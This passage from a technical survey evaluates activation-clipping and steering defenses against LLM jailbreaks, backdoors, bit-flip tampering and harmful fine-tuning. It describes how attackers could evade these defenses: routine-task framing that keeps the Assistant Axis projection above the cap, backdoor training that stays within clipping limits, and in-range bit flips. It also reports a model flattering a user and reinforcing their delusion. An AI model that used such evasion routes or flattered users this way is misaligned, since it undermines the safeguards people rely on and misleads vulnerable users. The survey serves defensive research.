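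No independent group appears to have replicated ABD's results. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks and defenses, lists ABD among methods that depend on a model's internal signals. According to the survey, such methods can transfer poorly between models, and adaptive or unfamiliar attacks may get past fixed detectors and steering directions.

### Other defenses inside the model

Two methods from 2026 also change a model's internal vectors while it runs, but neither limits individual coordinates. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi et al., 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a vector as a much longer list of features, most of them zero. The method records the features for the words of a harmful request, first alone and then inside a jailbreak prompt. Because the words are the same both times, differences in style affect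 the comparison less. A statistical test picks out the features that the jailbreak consistently changes, and the defense shifts those features back.

The result is equivalent to adding one fixed vector to the residual stream, so the autoencoder doesn't have to run during use. Unlike clipping, this shifts harmless and harmful inputs by the same amount.

Assogba and colleagues tested four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters against 13 attacks. At a given loss of general ability, their shift of the model's features gave better protection than a similar shift calculated from the ordinary coordinates. This held for types of attack left out of training and for PAIR, which revises its prompts using the target model's replies. The main drawback was that the models got steadily worse at following instructions as protection increased. The study did not test ABD, but the advantage of features over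 ordinary coordinates is indirect evidence against ABD's approach, since one coordinate can take part in many unrelated behaviors.

Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, adjust how much one layer adds to the residual stream. Their signal is attention entropy, which is near 0 when the model concentrates on one earlier token and near 1 when it spreads its attention evenly. If attention stays more spread out during the answer than it was while the model read the prompt, a control value C rises from 0 toward 1. The layer's contribution is then multiplied by

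clip(1 − sC, −1, 1)

where s sets the strength. Suppose a coordinate is 10 and the layer would add 2. A multiplier of 1 gives the normal 12, 0 gives 10, and −1 gives 8. The method therefore clips the multiplier and leaves the activations themselves without limits.

| Model | Attacks refused, without and with TERM | Harmless requests refused, without and with TERM |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.1%, 97.0% | 5.6%, 1.4% |
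| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4%, 98.4% | 5.0%, 0.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.3%, 89.3% | 13.7%, 6.8% |

Against AutoDAN, ABD's weak point, TERM reached 84% to 99% on these three models, though they are newer than the ones Gao and colleagues used. The gains were much smaller on some other models. For Qwen3-8B, refusals of attacks rose only from 66.7% to 68.4%. Qwen3-14B also refused more harmless requests with TERM, 7.4% compared with 2.9% before.

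Llama-3.1-8B refused 77.8% of the harmless requests when Dang and colleagues removed the comparison with each prompt's own baseline. This suggests that fixed settings can be risky even when they stop attacks well. The model refused only 41.7% of attacks, barely more than without a defense, when the researchers allowed the multiplier to shrink the layer's contribution but not reverse it. The researchers leave adaptive and multi-turn attacks to future work.

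Other methods retrain the model. *ASGuard* (2025) combines scaling of selected activations with fine-tuning, because scaling alone severely lowered scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. *X-Boundary* (2025) trains the model to keep harmful requests apart from harmless ones that resemble them. On Llama-3-8B, it defended against a multi-turn attack as well as Circuit Breakers, an earlier training method, and its refusal rate on harmless requests was 20 percentage points lower on average. Retraining takes more work than adding a formula to a few layers, as ABD does, but it can teach the model to distinguish harmful requests from those that only sound alarming. ABD's search doesn't reward that distinction.

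## Limiting one direction to stop jailbreaks: activation capping

Activation capping keeps a language model's internal vectors above a set level along a single direction, the Assistant Axis. In tests on two models, it halved the share of harmful answers to jailbreaks that tell the model to play a harmful character, and scores on four benchmarks stayed about the same. The tests covered only this family of jailbreaks. Activation capping changes much less of each vector than Activation Boundary Defense, but its limit lies inside the normal range, so it also alters many ordinary values.

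### How to find the Assistant Axis

A language model first learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, and further training then teaches it to answer as a helpful assistant. Lu and colleagues looked for the direction that separates this character from others in three models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The method has five steps:

1. Choose 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and write five instructions for each. Write 240 questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work.
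2. Combine each instruction with each question, which gives 1,200 responses per role. A second language model judges whether each response fully plays the role.
3. For each role, average the residual stream over all the tokens of the responses that fully play it.
4. Ask the same questions with neutral instructions, such as "Respond as yourself", or with none, and average those responses in the same way.
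5. Subtract the average of the role vectors from the default Assistant's vector, separately at each layer.

Suppose the vectors have only two coordinates, with (1, 7) for the default Assistant and (−3, 4) for the average role. The difference is (4, 3), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction v = (0.8, 0.6). The default Assistant's projection on v is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 7 = 5, and the average role's is 0.

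Subtracting two averages always gives some direction, so the researchers checked whether the Assistant Axis is meaningful. They calculated the first principal component of the role vectors, which is the direction along which those vectors differ most. In all three models, characters such as bards and ghosts were at one end of this direction, and characters such as reviewers and consultants were at the other, with the default Assistant close to them. Its cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis was above 0.60 in every layer (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

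Steering a model along the axis, by adding a multiple of the axis direction to the residual stream, also changes its behavior. When the researchers steered Qwen away from the Assistant and told it to act as an economist, it wrote that it had been born in São Paulo. Steering toward the Assistant made harmful answers to jailbreaks less common, and the model usually gave a harmless answer instead of refusing.

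Other directions could serve a similar purpose. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a comparable direction from Assistant and role-play responses, but uses it only for measurement and does not treat it as the unique direction for the Assistant. The choice of direction affects how well capping works, since Lu and colleagues prevented fewer harmful answers when they capped along the first principal component instead.

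### The update rule

At each chosen layer, capping replaces the residual-stream vector h as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h on it, and τ is the lower limit on that projection. Despite its name, capping sets no upper limit. If the projection is above τ, the minimum is 0 and h stays the same. If the projection is 2 and τ is 5, the minimum is 2 − 5 = −3, so the rule adds 3v to h and the projection becomes 5.

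The vector (4, −2) has a projection of 2 onto the two-coordinate direction v from before. Adding 3v gives (6.4, −0.2), whose projection is 5. Both coordinates change, but the component at right angles to v stays at −4.

The scaling is essential. Yoo and colleagues measured a length of 23.17 for the English axis in a middle layer of Qwen3-32B. Without scaling, a shortfall of 3 in the formula would move h by about 70.

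Capping a single layer did not produce useful effects, probably because later layers also write to the residual stream and can lower the projection again. Lu and colleagues tried capping bands of 4, 8 and 16 neighboring layers in Qwen and 8, 16 and 24 in Llama, at different depths. The best results came from capping layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. They published no capping settings for Gemma.

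### A limit near the Assistant's average

To set τ, the researchers calculated projections for 912,000 responses and tried the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th gave the best balance between reducing harmful answers and preserving benchmark scores.

Very few of the 912,000 responses, apparently less than 1%, came from the default Assistant. The researchers also collected responses for 240 character traits, such as "calm" or "sarcastic", apparently 2,400 per trait. Adding 1,200 for each role and each of five default settings gives exactly 912,000.

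The paper probably counts percentiles from the Assistant end of the pool. It reports that the 25th percentile is close to the default Assistant's average projection, which should be at a much higher percentile if the count started from the role-playing end. It also calls the 1st percentile stricter than the 25th, and a minimum becomes stricter as it rises. The released code describes capping as preventing activations from exceeding a threshold, which fits a direction that points away from the Assistant. If the count does start from the Assistant end, about three-quarters of the pooled responses fall below the chosen minimum.

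Whichever direction the percentiles are counted in, a limit at the Assistant's average is much tighter than the range observed in ordinary use. If ordinary projections are spread evenly around their average, capping raises the roughly half that fall below it. Anthropic, which supported the research, describes capping as a light-touch method that acts only when activations drift beyond a normal range. That description would fit a limit near the lowest value the Assistant normally reaches, but it understates how often a limit at the average acts.

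The tests may not include any limit near the edge of the observed range. If percentiles count from the Assistant end, a quarter of the pooled responses fall below even the loosest limit, the 75th percentile, and the 1st percentile is the tightest. The 1st percentile was among the better settings for Qwen when the researchers capped along the first principal component, but capping along that component worked less well overall.

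### Limits from whole responses, applied to single tokens

Each recorded value also appears to be an average over a whole response, since 912,000 responses would contain far more than 912,000 tokens. The released code also extracts one average per response. In the tests, however, Lu and colleagues applied the cap at every token.

Single tokens vary more than averages do. Suppose the tokens of an ordinary response have projections that follow a bell curve with an average of 10 and a standard deviation of 4, and the limit is also 10. The response as a whole meets the limit exactly, but half of its tokens fall below it. Raising those tokens to 10 lifts the response's average to

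10 + 4/√(2π) ≈ 11.6

The capped response is more Assistant-like than a typical response. Capping therefore pushes ordinary responses along the axis as well as unusual ones, and the push grows with the variation between tokens.

This doesn't invalidate the test results, because they come from the model with the cap applied this way. But the percentile is a poor guide to how often the cap acts. Anyone who reuses the method should measure how many tokens it affects in ordinary conversations and by how much.

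### Results on jailbreaks and benchmarks

The main safety test used 1,100 prompts, covering 44 categories of harm, from an existing set of persona-based jailbreaks. Each prompt tells the model to play someone likely to cooperate with a harmful request, such as an eco-extremist, and then asks a question. The language model DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers, and in a check on 200 of them its judgments matched a human's 91.6% of the time.

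An article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *Assistants That Assist Consistently*, gives the rates for each model:

| Model | Harmful answers without capping | Harmful answers with capping | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 83% | 41% | 51% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65% | 33% | 49% |

Lu and colleagues write that capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60%, but a 60% reduction would have brought the rates down to about 33% and 26%, lower than the table shows. Anthropic's summary of the same research gives roughly 50%, which is the safer figure because it matches the table.

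Errors by the judge can't explain a reduction this large, but the capped models were still far from safe. Asked the harmful questions without a jailbreak, the three uncapped models gave harmful answers only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. An attacker who can try several persona prompts against a capped model would probably soon find one that works.

To check for side effects, the researchers used four benchmarks:

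| Benchmark | What it tests | Problems used |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following exact instructions | 541 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many subjects | 1,400 |
| GSM8K | Math word problems | 1,000 |
| EQ-Bench | Emotional intelligence | 171 |

Scores stayed at about their original level, and a few rose. Qwen went from 81% to 83% on GSM8K, and Llama from 83.1% to 84.1% on EQ-Bench. These gains are too small to show a real improvement, since a score of 81% on 1,000 problems has a margin of error of about 2.4 points. The researchers also found that running the models with different software lowered scores by 2% to 3%, as large a change as the gains.

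A more serious weakness is that the researchers chose the layers and the limit using the same jailbreaks and benchmarks they report results on. With three band widths, four percentiles and several depths, they compared dozens of settings per model. The best of many noisy results tends to look better than it would on new data. Luck can hardly explain a drop from 83% to 41%, but it could hide a loss of a point or two on a benchmark. To rank the settings, the researchers also added up the changes on all four benchmarks, so a gain in math could offset a loss in emotional intelligence.

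### A conversation that drifted

Capping may be more useful in emotional and philosophical conversations, where models drift without any attack. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, these topics lowered the projection, while coding kept it high. A statistical model using only the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's projection.

In one of the longer case studies, a user talks to Qwen about whether it is conscious. Qwen hedges at first, but the user insists that something more is going on, and the projection falls as Qwen begins to agree. When the user mentions that their family is worried, Qwen replies, "You're not losing touch with reality", and calls the user a pioneer. When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping on, Qwen stayed cautious about its own consciousness, did not reinforce the delusion, and encouraged healthier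 behavior.

In a replay, the user's later messages respond to answers that the capped model never gave. A user talking to the capped model might have calmed down earlier or tried harder to persuade it. The researchers also used the case studies to confirm their choice of settings, so these examples illustrate the method but don't test it independently.

### Attacks outside the test

Persona-based jailbreaks are the attacks most likely to move a model along the Assistant Axis, since both involve role-play. Lu and colleagues did not test attacks that leave the model's persona unchanged, such as optimized strings of characters or requests in code. They also did not test an attacker who knows about the cap and optimizes against it.

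In the paper's data, technical questions, practical how-to requests and small, well-defined tasks keep the projection high. If an attacker writes a harmful request as a routine technical task, the projection might therefore stay above the limit, where capping does nothing.

One case study shows that a normal projection doesn't guarantee a safe answer. After a user prompted Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, the projection fell, and Qwen answered several unethical requests. Harmless questions about trading then brought the projection back to the Assistant's usual range, but when the user next asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in only half of the repeated runs. With capping on from the start, Qwen still accepted the role but refused the harmful requests or suggested legal alternatives.

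Distance from the Assistant is also an imperfect sign of danger. In another experiment, the researchers gave Qwen one of 275 roles and an unrelated question in the first turn, then a harmful question in the second. Across the three models, the correlation between the first-turn projection and the rate of harmful answers in the second turn was 0.39 to 0.52 in absolute value, so the projection explained about 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles lie about equally far from the Assistant, so a cap restrains both, but the demon gave harmful answers more often.

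Capping might also work partly by strengthening the model's tendency to refuse. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six models along directions for traits such as openness and self-awareness. Depending on the trait, this raised the success rate of simple jailbreaks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. In five of the six models, the effect depended closely on how much the trait's direction overlapped with the direction that controls refusal. When they removed the overlapping part, the effect on jailbreaks shrank.

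The same test on the Assistant Axis would show how much of its benefit comes from refusal. If most of it does, capping along the refusal direction might protect against more kinds of attack. However, steered models usually gave a harmless answer instead of refusing, which suggests that refusal doesn't explain all of the benefit.

### Limits set in English

Lu and colleagues found the axis and set the limit in English. Yoo and colleagues extracted the axis again for Qwen3-32B in 31 languages, using 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Two separate runs in English gave axes with a cosine similarity of 0.969, so the method is consistent. Between English and the other languages, the similarity averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili.

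The English and Swahili axes have a similarity of 0.378, so moving a vector by 3 along the English axis moves it by only 1.1 along the Swahili one. It also moves the vector by about 2.8 at right angles to the Swahili axis, with unknown effects.

The limit transfers even less well, because the model's average default state is below it in all 30 other languages. The gap is generally larger for languages with less text on the web. Earlier studies found that models are also easier to jailbreak in these languages.

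Yoo and colleagues did not test capping in other languages, so it is unknown whether it would make the model safer, make its answers worse, or both. They did test steering in nine languages against AIM, a well-known persona jailbreak. Strong steering toward the Assistant cut the rate of harmful help from 51.1% to 22.9%. Each language's own axis worked slightly better than the English one, but the difference was clear at only one steering strength, where it was 1.8 points.

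The English direction is therefore useful in other languages despite the low similarities, and the English limit is the bigger problem. A separate limit for each language may not be enough, since the best percentile might also differ.

### Creative and emotional conversations

Lu and colleagues found that the projection also falls in response to some harmless messages, such as requests for writing in a particular voice or users sharing something painful. In Gemma, some writing conversations drifted for this reason. A cap acts most strongly on these responses, so a novelist who asks for a convincing villain may get dialogue that sounds like a consultant's.

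None of the four benchmarks tests fiction or role-play. Lu and colleagues included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping could weaken emotional intelligence. But its 171 questions do not measure whether a distressed user would find a long conversation with the capped model cold or repetitive. In the case studies, the capped models still offered emotional support and encouraged users to turn to other people as well, though the researchers do not claim that these were the best possible answers.

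A looser limit would interfere less with legitimate writing but would probably stop fewer jailbreaks. Another option is to turn capping off when a user asks for fiction, but attackers could then present their requests as fiction.

### Tests by other groups

The study by Yoo and colleagues partly confirms the original work, but not the results of capping itself. Their English axis, built from a fraction of the roles and questions, had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, and steering along the axis again reduced persona-based jailbreaks.

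*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found drift in coding, where the original work had found little. The study placed real programming sessions in the context of 23 models and then asked unrelated questions, such as what the model's favorite programming language was. A model that normally says it has no preferences might now choose Python. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how well the answer fits the usual assistant character, 17 of the 23 models scored at least 0.30 lower after a programming session than after meaningless text of the same length.

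Lu and colleagues had found that coding conversations keep a model close to the Assistant, but they measured the projection in short simulated chats, while Ding and colleagues judged the answers in much longer sessions. Much of the drift that Ding and colleagues found was also harmless. They define drift as a change in how the answers read and don't assume that the model's internal state has changed, so their results don't show whether capping would help.

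Ding and colleagues reversed the drift by inserting a short exchange that reminded the model of its role and showed the kind of answer expected. This restored the usual character in nearly all the models they measured. Unlike capping, the method needs no access to activations, so it works through an ordinary chat interface. However, the drift they measured was not caused by an attack, and a jailbreak prompt could include an instruction to ignore the reminder.

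A grant proposal, Manifund's *Assistant axis detection of persona drift in conditionally misaligned models*, describes preliminary tests of the published capping settings for Qwen. The applicants wrote a misaligned opening for the model's answer and let the model continue it. Capping did not reliably stop the misaligned behavior, even at the most aggressive setting. The applicants say this situation is probably unrealistic, and the proposal gives no success rates.

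Anyone can try a capped Llama 3.3 70B in a public demonstration on Neuronpedia, a website for studying the internals of language models. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) invited visitors to attack it and noted that it is "not unbreakable" in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*. Lu and colleagues call use in real products an open challenge. They did not test models trained to reason at length before answering, and they turned off Qwen's optional reasoning mode. A reasoning model could need different limits for its private reasoning and its final answer, because the two may lie at different points along the axis.

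## Whether clipping helps against tampered models

Clipping stops most backdoors in image classifiers when the attacker has altered only the training data. It also reduces the harm from deliberate bit flips that produce huge values, but not from flips that leave every value in its normal range. No study appears to have tested range limits against harmful fine-tuning, and anyone who has a copy of the model can remove the clipping.

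Clipping can help only if it remains in place after the tampering and the tampering pushes some values outside the limits.

| What the attacker controls | Does the clip stay in place? | Do values leave the limits? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Yes, if the defender adds it after training | Usually, when the trigger appears |
| Some bits of memory | Yes, unless the attacker also changes the limits or the code | Only with some flips |
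| A fine-tuning service | Yes, if the host enforces it | Unknown |
| The whole model | No | Makes no difference |

### Why backdoors cause large activations

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever the input contains a trigger. In an image classifier, the trigger may be a small patch that the attacker added to some of the training images, usually along with a false label. The trained classifier handles images without the patch normally, so its buyer has no reason to suspect anything.

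To change the model's output, the trigger has to outweigh everything else in the picture. Suppose a photo of a cat gives the class "cat" a score of 10. When the trigger appears, a neuron that never exceeds 6 on clean images jumps to 25 and raises the score for "truck" from 0 to 25, so the model outputs "truck". If the defender clips the neuron at 6, the score for "truck" reaches only 6 and the model outputs "cat".

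*Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2023) treats a backdoor as a form of overfitting, in which the network becomes far too confident about one pattern. A companion paper, *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* (Wang, Miller and Kesidis, 2023), reports that similar clipping also improves classifiers that overfit for reasons other than tampering, such as having too few training examples of some classes.

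The defender profiles the model after the tampering, but a backdoor stays inactive on clean images, so it doesn't raise the limits. The profiling images must therefore contain no triggers. A later method, *PAD-FT* (2024), needs no separate clean dataset because it selects training images that appear clean and sets the limits from those. Any triggered image that passes this selection could loosen the limits.

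### How maximum-margin clipping sets its limits

An early version of this defense, MM-BM, looked for the lowest limits that kept the network accurate on a small clean set. Wang and colleagues' method, MMAC (maximum-margin activation clipping), instead lowers the limits until no input can make the network extremely confident. It measures confidence by the margin, which is the highest logit minus the second highest. The method minimizes

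average of (clipped logit − original logit)² on clean images + λ × average of the largest margins found for each class

The first term keeps the network's behavior on clean images the same. For the second, a program starts from random images and changes them step by step to make the margin for each class as large as possible. The method then adjusts the limits to shrink those margins and repeats both steps. It raises λ while accuracy on the clean set is above a target such as 95%, and lowers λ when accuracy is below it.

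The defender doesn't need to know the trigger, the target class or even whether the model has a backdoor. The network's weights stay the same. In convolutional layers, all neurons in a feature map share one limit. Wang and colleagues used 50 clean images per class for CIFAR-10 and five per class for three other datasets.

### Detecting triggers by comparing two networks

Wang and colleagues also built a detector, MMDF, which runs each image through both the original and the clipped network. The detector flags an image if clipping changes the answer or shrinks the margin much more than it does for clean images. For example, if clipping normally lowers the margin by about 1, the detector would flag an image whose margin falls from 20 to 5, even if both networks give the same answer.

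When MMDF flags an image, it excludes the original network's answer and picks the clipped network's highest-scoring remaining class. The table shows the share of images containing the trigger that each CIFAR-10 classifier assigned to the attacker's class.

| Trigger | No defense | MM-BM | MMAC | MMDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 99.41% | 1.49% | 2.21% | 0.09% |
| Faint version of the patch | 95.08% | 3.45% | 4.00% | 1.24% |
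| Slight warping of the image | 96.25% | 9.85% | 4.24% | 2.66% |
| Different trigger for each image | 94.26% | 1.57% | 1.70% | 3.37% |
| Patch, with correct training labels | 94.13% | 1.79% | 1.74% | 0.01% |
| Faint chessboard over the whole image | 99.26% | 81.77% | 26.19% | 0.45% |

MMAC does much better than MM-BM only on the chessboard pattern, and it takes 274 seconds per network, compared with 25 for MM-BM. The chessboard changes each pixel by 3/255 and raises activations only slightly above their clean levels. It resembles the small whole-image changes that make adversarial images hard to stop. MMAC's results on the chessboard also varied widely between trained networks.

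MMDF almost eliminates the attacker's chosen answer, partly because it rules out that answer on every image it flags. The replacement answer may still be wrong. With the chessboard, the attack succeeded on 0.45% of images, but the network classified only 67.35% correctly.

On a network without a backdoor, MMAC lowered accuracy from 91.41% to 87.47%, and MMDF lowered it to 88.99%. Since MMDF keeps the original answer for any image it doesn't flag, a loss of 2.42 points means it wrongly flagged at least 2.4% of clean images, compared with a target of 0.5%.

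### An attacker who trains around the limits

Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who controls all training, knows the defense and has the defender's clean images. The attacker repeatedly estimates the clipping limits and trains the network to respond to the trigger while keeping its activations within them. A weight β sets how strongly the training favors staying within the limits.

| β | Clean accuracy, no defense | Attack success, MMAC | Attack success, MMDF |
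|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90.03% | 2.48% | 0.13% |
| 1 | 88.68% | 15.76% | 0.30% |
| 5 | 82.33% | 39.40% | 5.57% |
| 10 | 77.77% | 53.08% | 2.28% |

The researchers argue that the attack largely fails, because a network that has lost this much accuracy would look suspicious. This is convincing for the last two rows but less so for β = 1, where accuracy is only about three points below that of a network with an ordinary patch backdoor. A buyer with nothing to compare it to might not notice the drop. The test also used only the patch trigger. An attacker who started from the chessboard trigger, which already barely raises activations, might lose less accuracy.

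### Separate limits for each neuron

*UNIT* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) learns a separate upper limit for every neuron, much as FitAct does for hardware faults. It minimizes the ordinary training loss plus α times the sum of the limits, using 5% of the clean training data. After each step, it doubles α if accuracy on held-out images has dropped by no more than 2 points, and halves it otherwise.

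Across 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, UNIT reduced the average success rate from 98.39% to 3.20%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.26% to 91.77%. The best of seven other defenses left a success rate of 8.08%. UNIT did worst against an attack designed to make triggered images produce activations similar to those of clean images. That attack still succeeded 15.03% of the time.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether the limits needed to be learned. Against an advanced attack, they set every neuron's limit the same number of standard deviations above that neuron's average. At 3.5 standard deviations, accuracy was 90% but the attack still succeeded 20% of the time. At 1.5, the attack succeeded only 4% of the time but accuracy fell to 40%. UNIT, which learns the limits, reduced the attack's success rate to 4.02% with 91.64% accuracy. Some neurons respond to both ordinary features and the trigger,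 and a rule that ignores how much each neuron matters for ordinary images can't separate the two well.

UNIT also cut a patch trigger's success rate from 100% to 5.78% on a vision transformer, while lowering accuracy by 3.23 points. On six networks with no backdoor, it lowered accuracy by 0.32 to 2.83 points.

### Backdoors in language models

In a text classifier, the trigger can be a rare word, an added sentence, a grammatical structure or a writing style. In *BadActs*, Yi, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested all four on BERT, a 110-million-parameter language model they trained to classify reviews, news and offensive posts. Their method learns the narrowest range for each neuron that barely changes accuracy on clean texts.

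It clips only suspicious texts, meaning those for which too few neurons are within three standard deviations of their usual average. The threshold also flags 20% of clean texts. Clipping only the flagged texts kept average accuracy on clean texts at 93.10%, compared with 90.71% when the researchers clipped every text, and the attacks succeeded only slightly more often.

With the defense on, attacks succeeded 23.90% of the time on average, compared with 71.23% for the better of two defenses that delete suspicious words. The rate was about 10% when the trigger was a rare word and about 35% when it was grammar or style. The backdoor doesn't account for all of that 35%, because rewriting a text can cause errors in any classifier. Models without a backdoor classified only 66.21% of offensive posts correctly when the posts were rewritten in a biblical style.

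Yi and colleagues also trained backdoored models to keep the activations of triggered texts close to those of clean ones. On movie reviews, this training lowered the defended model's accuracy on texts with the grammar trigger from 57.24% to 43.64%, which is worse than guessing between the two classes. With the rare-word trigger, accuracy fell only from 81.14% to 75.00%.

None of these studies tested a model that writes text. MMAC would be hard to apply directly to a chatbot, because it searches for the largest margin of every class and a chatbot chooses among more than 100,000 possible tokens at each step. A backdoor could also change the content of a whole answer without making any single token unusually certain.

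### Deliberate flips that create huge values

An attacker who can alter a running model's memory, for example through a hardware flaw or compromised software, can choose which bits to flip. A few well-chosen flips can do far more damage than many random ones. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, cite research in which such flips planted a backdoor or changed which tools an AI agent used.

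The most direct test of clipping comes from *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019), a study of single-bit flips in image networks. The researchers counted a weight as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits lowered accuracy by more than a tenth. For the two large networks below, they sampled 20,000 weights and flipped only the leading exponent bit.

| Network | Upper limit on activations | Accuracy before any flip | Vulnerable weights |
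|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | None | 56.52% | 47.34% |
| AlexNet | Recorded maximum of each layer | 56.52% | 5.32% |
| AlexNet | 6 in every layer | 39.80% | 2.8% |
| VGG-16 | None | 64.28% | 41.13% |
| VGG-16 | Recorded maximum of each layer | 64.28% | 12.14% |
| VGG-16 | 6 in every layer | 38.58% | 11.67% |

Clipping at the recorded maximum protected most of the vulnerable weights without lowering accuracy. A tighter limit lowered accuracy sharply and, in VGG-16, hardly helped.

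Clipping makes a random fault about nine times less likely to damage AlexNet. But an attacker who can choose which bit to flip needs only one vulnerable weight, and 5.32% of AlexNet's 61 million weights, or more than three million, are still vulnerable with clipping. Clipping may slow down an attacker who can reach only certain places in memory, but it offers little protection against one who can reach any place.

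Language models are also very sensitive to flips of this kind. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) reports that flipping one chosen exponent bit reduced each of three reasoning models to 0% accuracy on math problems. The paper doesn't test clipping. FT2 would be a poor choice here, because it sets its limits from the values it sees while the model reads the prompt, and a damaged weight can already produce huge values at that stage. The limits would have to come from an earlier run on the intact model.

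### Deliberate flips that stay in range

Flipping a weight's sign bit turns 0.4 into −0.4, which is usually still an ordinary value for the layer. Galil and colleagues showed that well-chosen sign flips can still do severe damage. *Terminal Brain Damage* had earlier concluded that they could not, since a sign flip changes a typical weight by at most 2. In Galil and colleagues' experiments, two sign flips reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by 99.8%, and two reduced the language model Qwen3-30B-A3B's score on 50 math problems from 78% to 0%. The language model still scored 70% after 27 random sign flips.

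Other attacks avoid extreme values. *SBFA* (2025) and *TFL* (2026) both consider only flips that leave a weight within its layer's normal range, because larger changes are easy to detect or can crash the program. Clipping weights to that range therefore doesn't undo the flips. *BitHydra* (2025), a study of flips that make language models write needlessly long answers, tried clipping each layer's weights to their original range. This helped somewhat on one model, DeepSeek-R1, but its answers still averaged about 1,787 tokens.

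Changing a weight can push an activation out of range even if the weight itself stays in range, depending on the number it multiplies. In the small language model OPT-125M, Liu and Chen found one coordinate that normally reaches about 6, while its neighbors stay between −0.2 and 0.2. If a bit flip changes a weight by 0.5, the output shifts by 3 when the weight multiplies 6, but by only 0.1 when it multiplies 0.2. If the output normally ranges from −8 to 8, it will often stay within those limits even after a shift of 3.

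Liu and Chen protect the model by rotating the vectors, which spreads a large coordinate over many others, and rotating the weights to match. In two dimensions, a vector of (6, 0) becomes about (4.2, 4.2). Apart from rounding, the model computes the same result, but no single weight multiplies an extreme value anymore. Without protection, 2 to 18 chosen bit flips ruined each of eight language models with 8-bit weights. With rotation, two of the models withstood 78 and 98 flips, and the other six withstood all 100 flips tried. Rotation slowed prompt processing by 5.2% to 14.1% in the four models they timed.

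Using 8-bit numbers protects image networks well against random bit flips, but these results show that an attacker can still ruin a language model by combining several ordinary-looking changes. A checksum over the stored weights detects a changed bit regardless of the resulting value, as long as the attacker can't also alter the checksum. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that no existing defense is designed to protect AI agents against bit flips chosen by an attacker.

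### Fine-tuning through a provider

Some providers let customers fine-tune a model by uploading training examples, but run the training themselves and keep the weights. *Antibody* (2026) describes the risk that harmful examples in a customer's data could undo the model's safety training. A clip in the provider's code would stay in place after this fine-tuning, since the customer can't edit that code.

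Clipping may have no effect on a tampered model, because a model that has learned to answer harmful requests might process them much like ordinary ones, without unusual activations. If the clip is active during training, the weights can also adapt to it, as they did when Kanai and colleagues bounded an image classifier's logits with tanh. Activation Boundary Defense also depends on safety training, which the harmful examples remove.

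The provider would also have to choose which limits to use. Limits from the original model could clip legitimate changes that customers paid for, but new limits from the fine-tuned model would include the effects of any harmful changes in the normal range.

The closest research restricts how far a model's activations may drift during fine-tuning, rather than clipping them during use. *Safety Anchor* (2026) groups these methods with others that restrict weights or gradients, and concludes that training can get around all of them because a large model can produce the same behavior in many ways. In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue from theory that restricting either weights or activations alone is not enough. Their method restricts both, and had the lowest rates of harmful answers among the methods they compared on four language models.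 These findings make it unlikely that range limits alone would prevent harmful fine-tuning, but they don't show how much such limits would reduce the harm.

### Models that anyone can download

When a developer releases a model's weights, each user runs the model with their own code and can leave out the clip. A developer could build the clip into the network itself. For example, two ReLU neurons can limit a value to between 0 and 6:

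clip(x, 0, 6) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 6)

With an upper limit of 6, an input of 9 gives 9 − 3 = 6, and an input of 4 gives 4 − 0 = 4. Building the clip into the network this way would stop someone from leaving it out by accident, but anyone with the weights can still edit the neurons that do the clipping or train the network further.

Stronger safeguards have the same weakness. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, write that no known method definitively prevents people from training open weights for harmful purposes. They developed a way to make further training much slower without changing the model's answers, then proved that an attacker with enough knowledge can undo this defense and a broad class of similar ones.

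Rosati and colleagues distinguish between preventing accidental misuse and stopping a determined attacker. A clip in a released model could still help prevent accidental misuse, because many users will run the model unmodified. It would protect those users from bit flips, and perhaps from some jailbreaks that their customers try.

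## What clipping costs a language model

Clipping has little effect on a language model's speed or accuracy if activations on ordinary text almost never exceed the limits. FT2 adds about 3% to the running time, and setting the limits using the wrong kind of text loses one or two correct answers in a hundred. Tighter limits can ruin a model, because many language models depend on a few enormous activations that look like faults. Small losses in rarely tested abilities are harder to rule out.

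### A few enormous values

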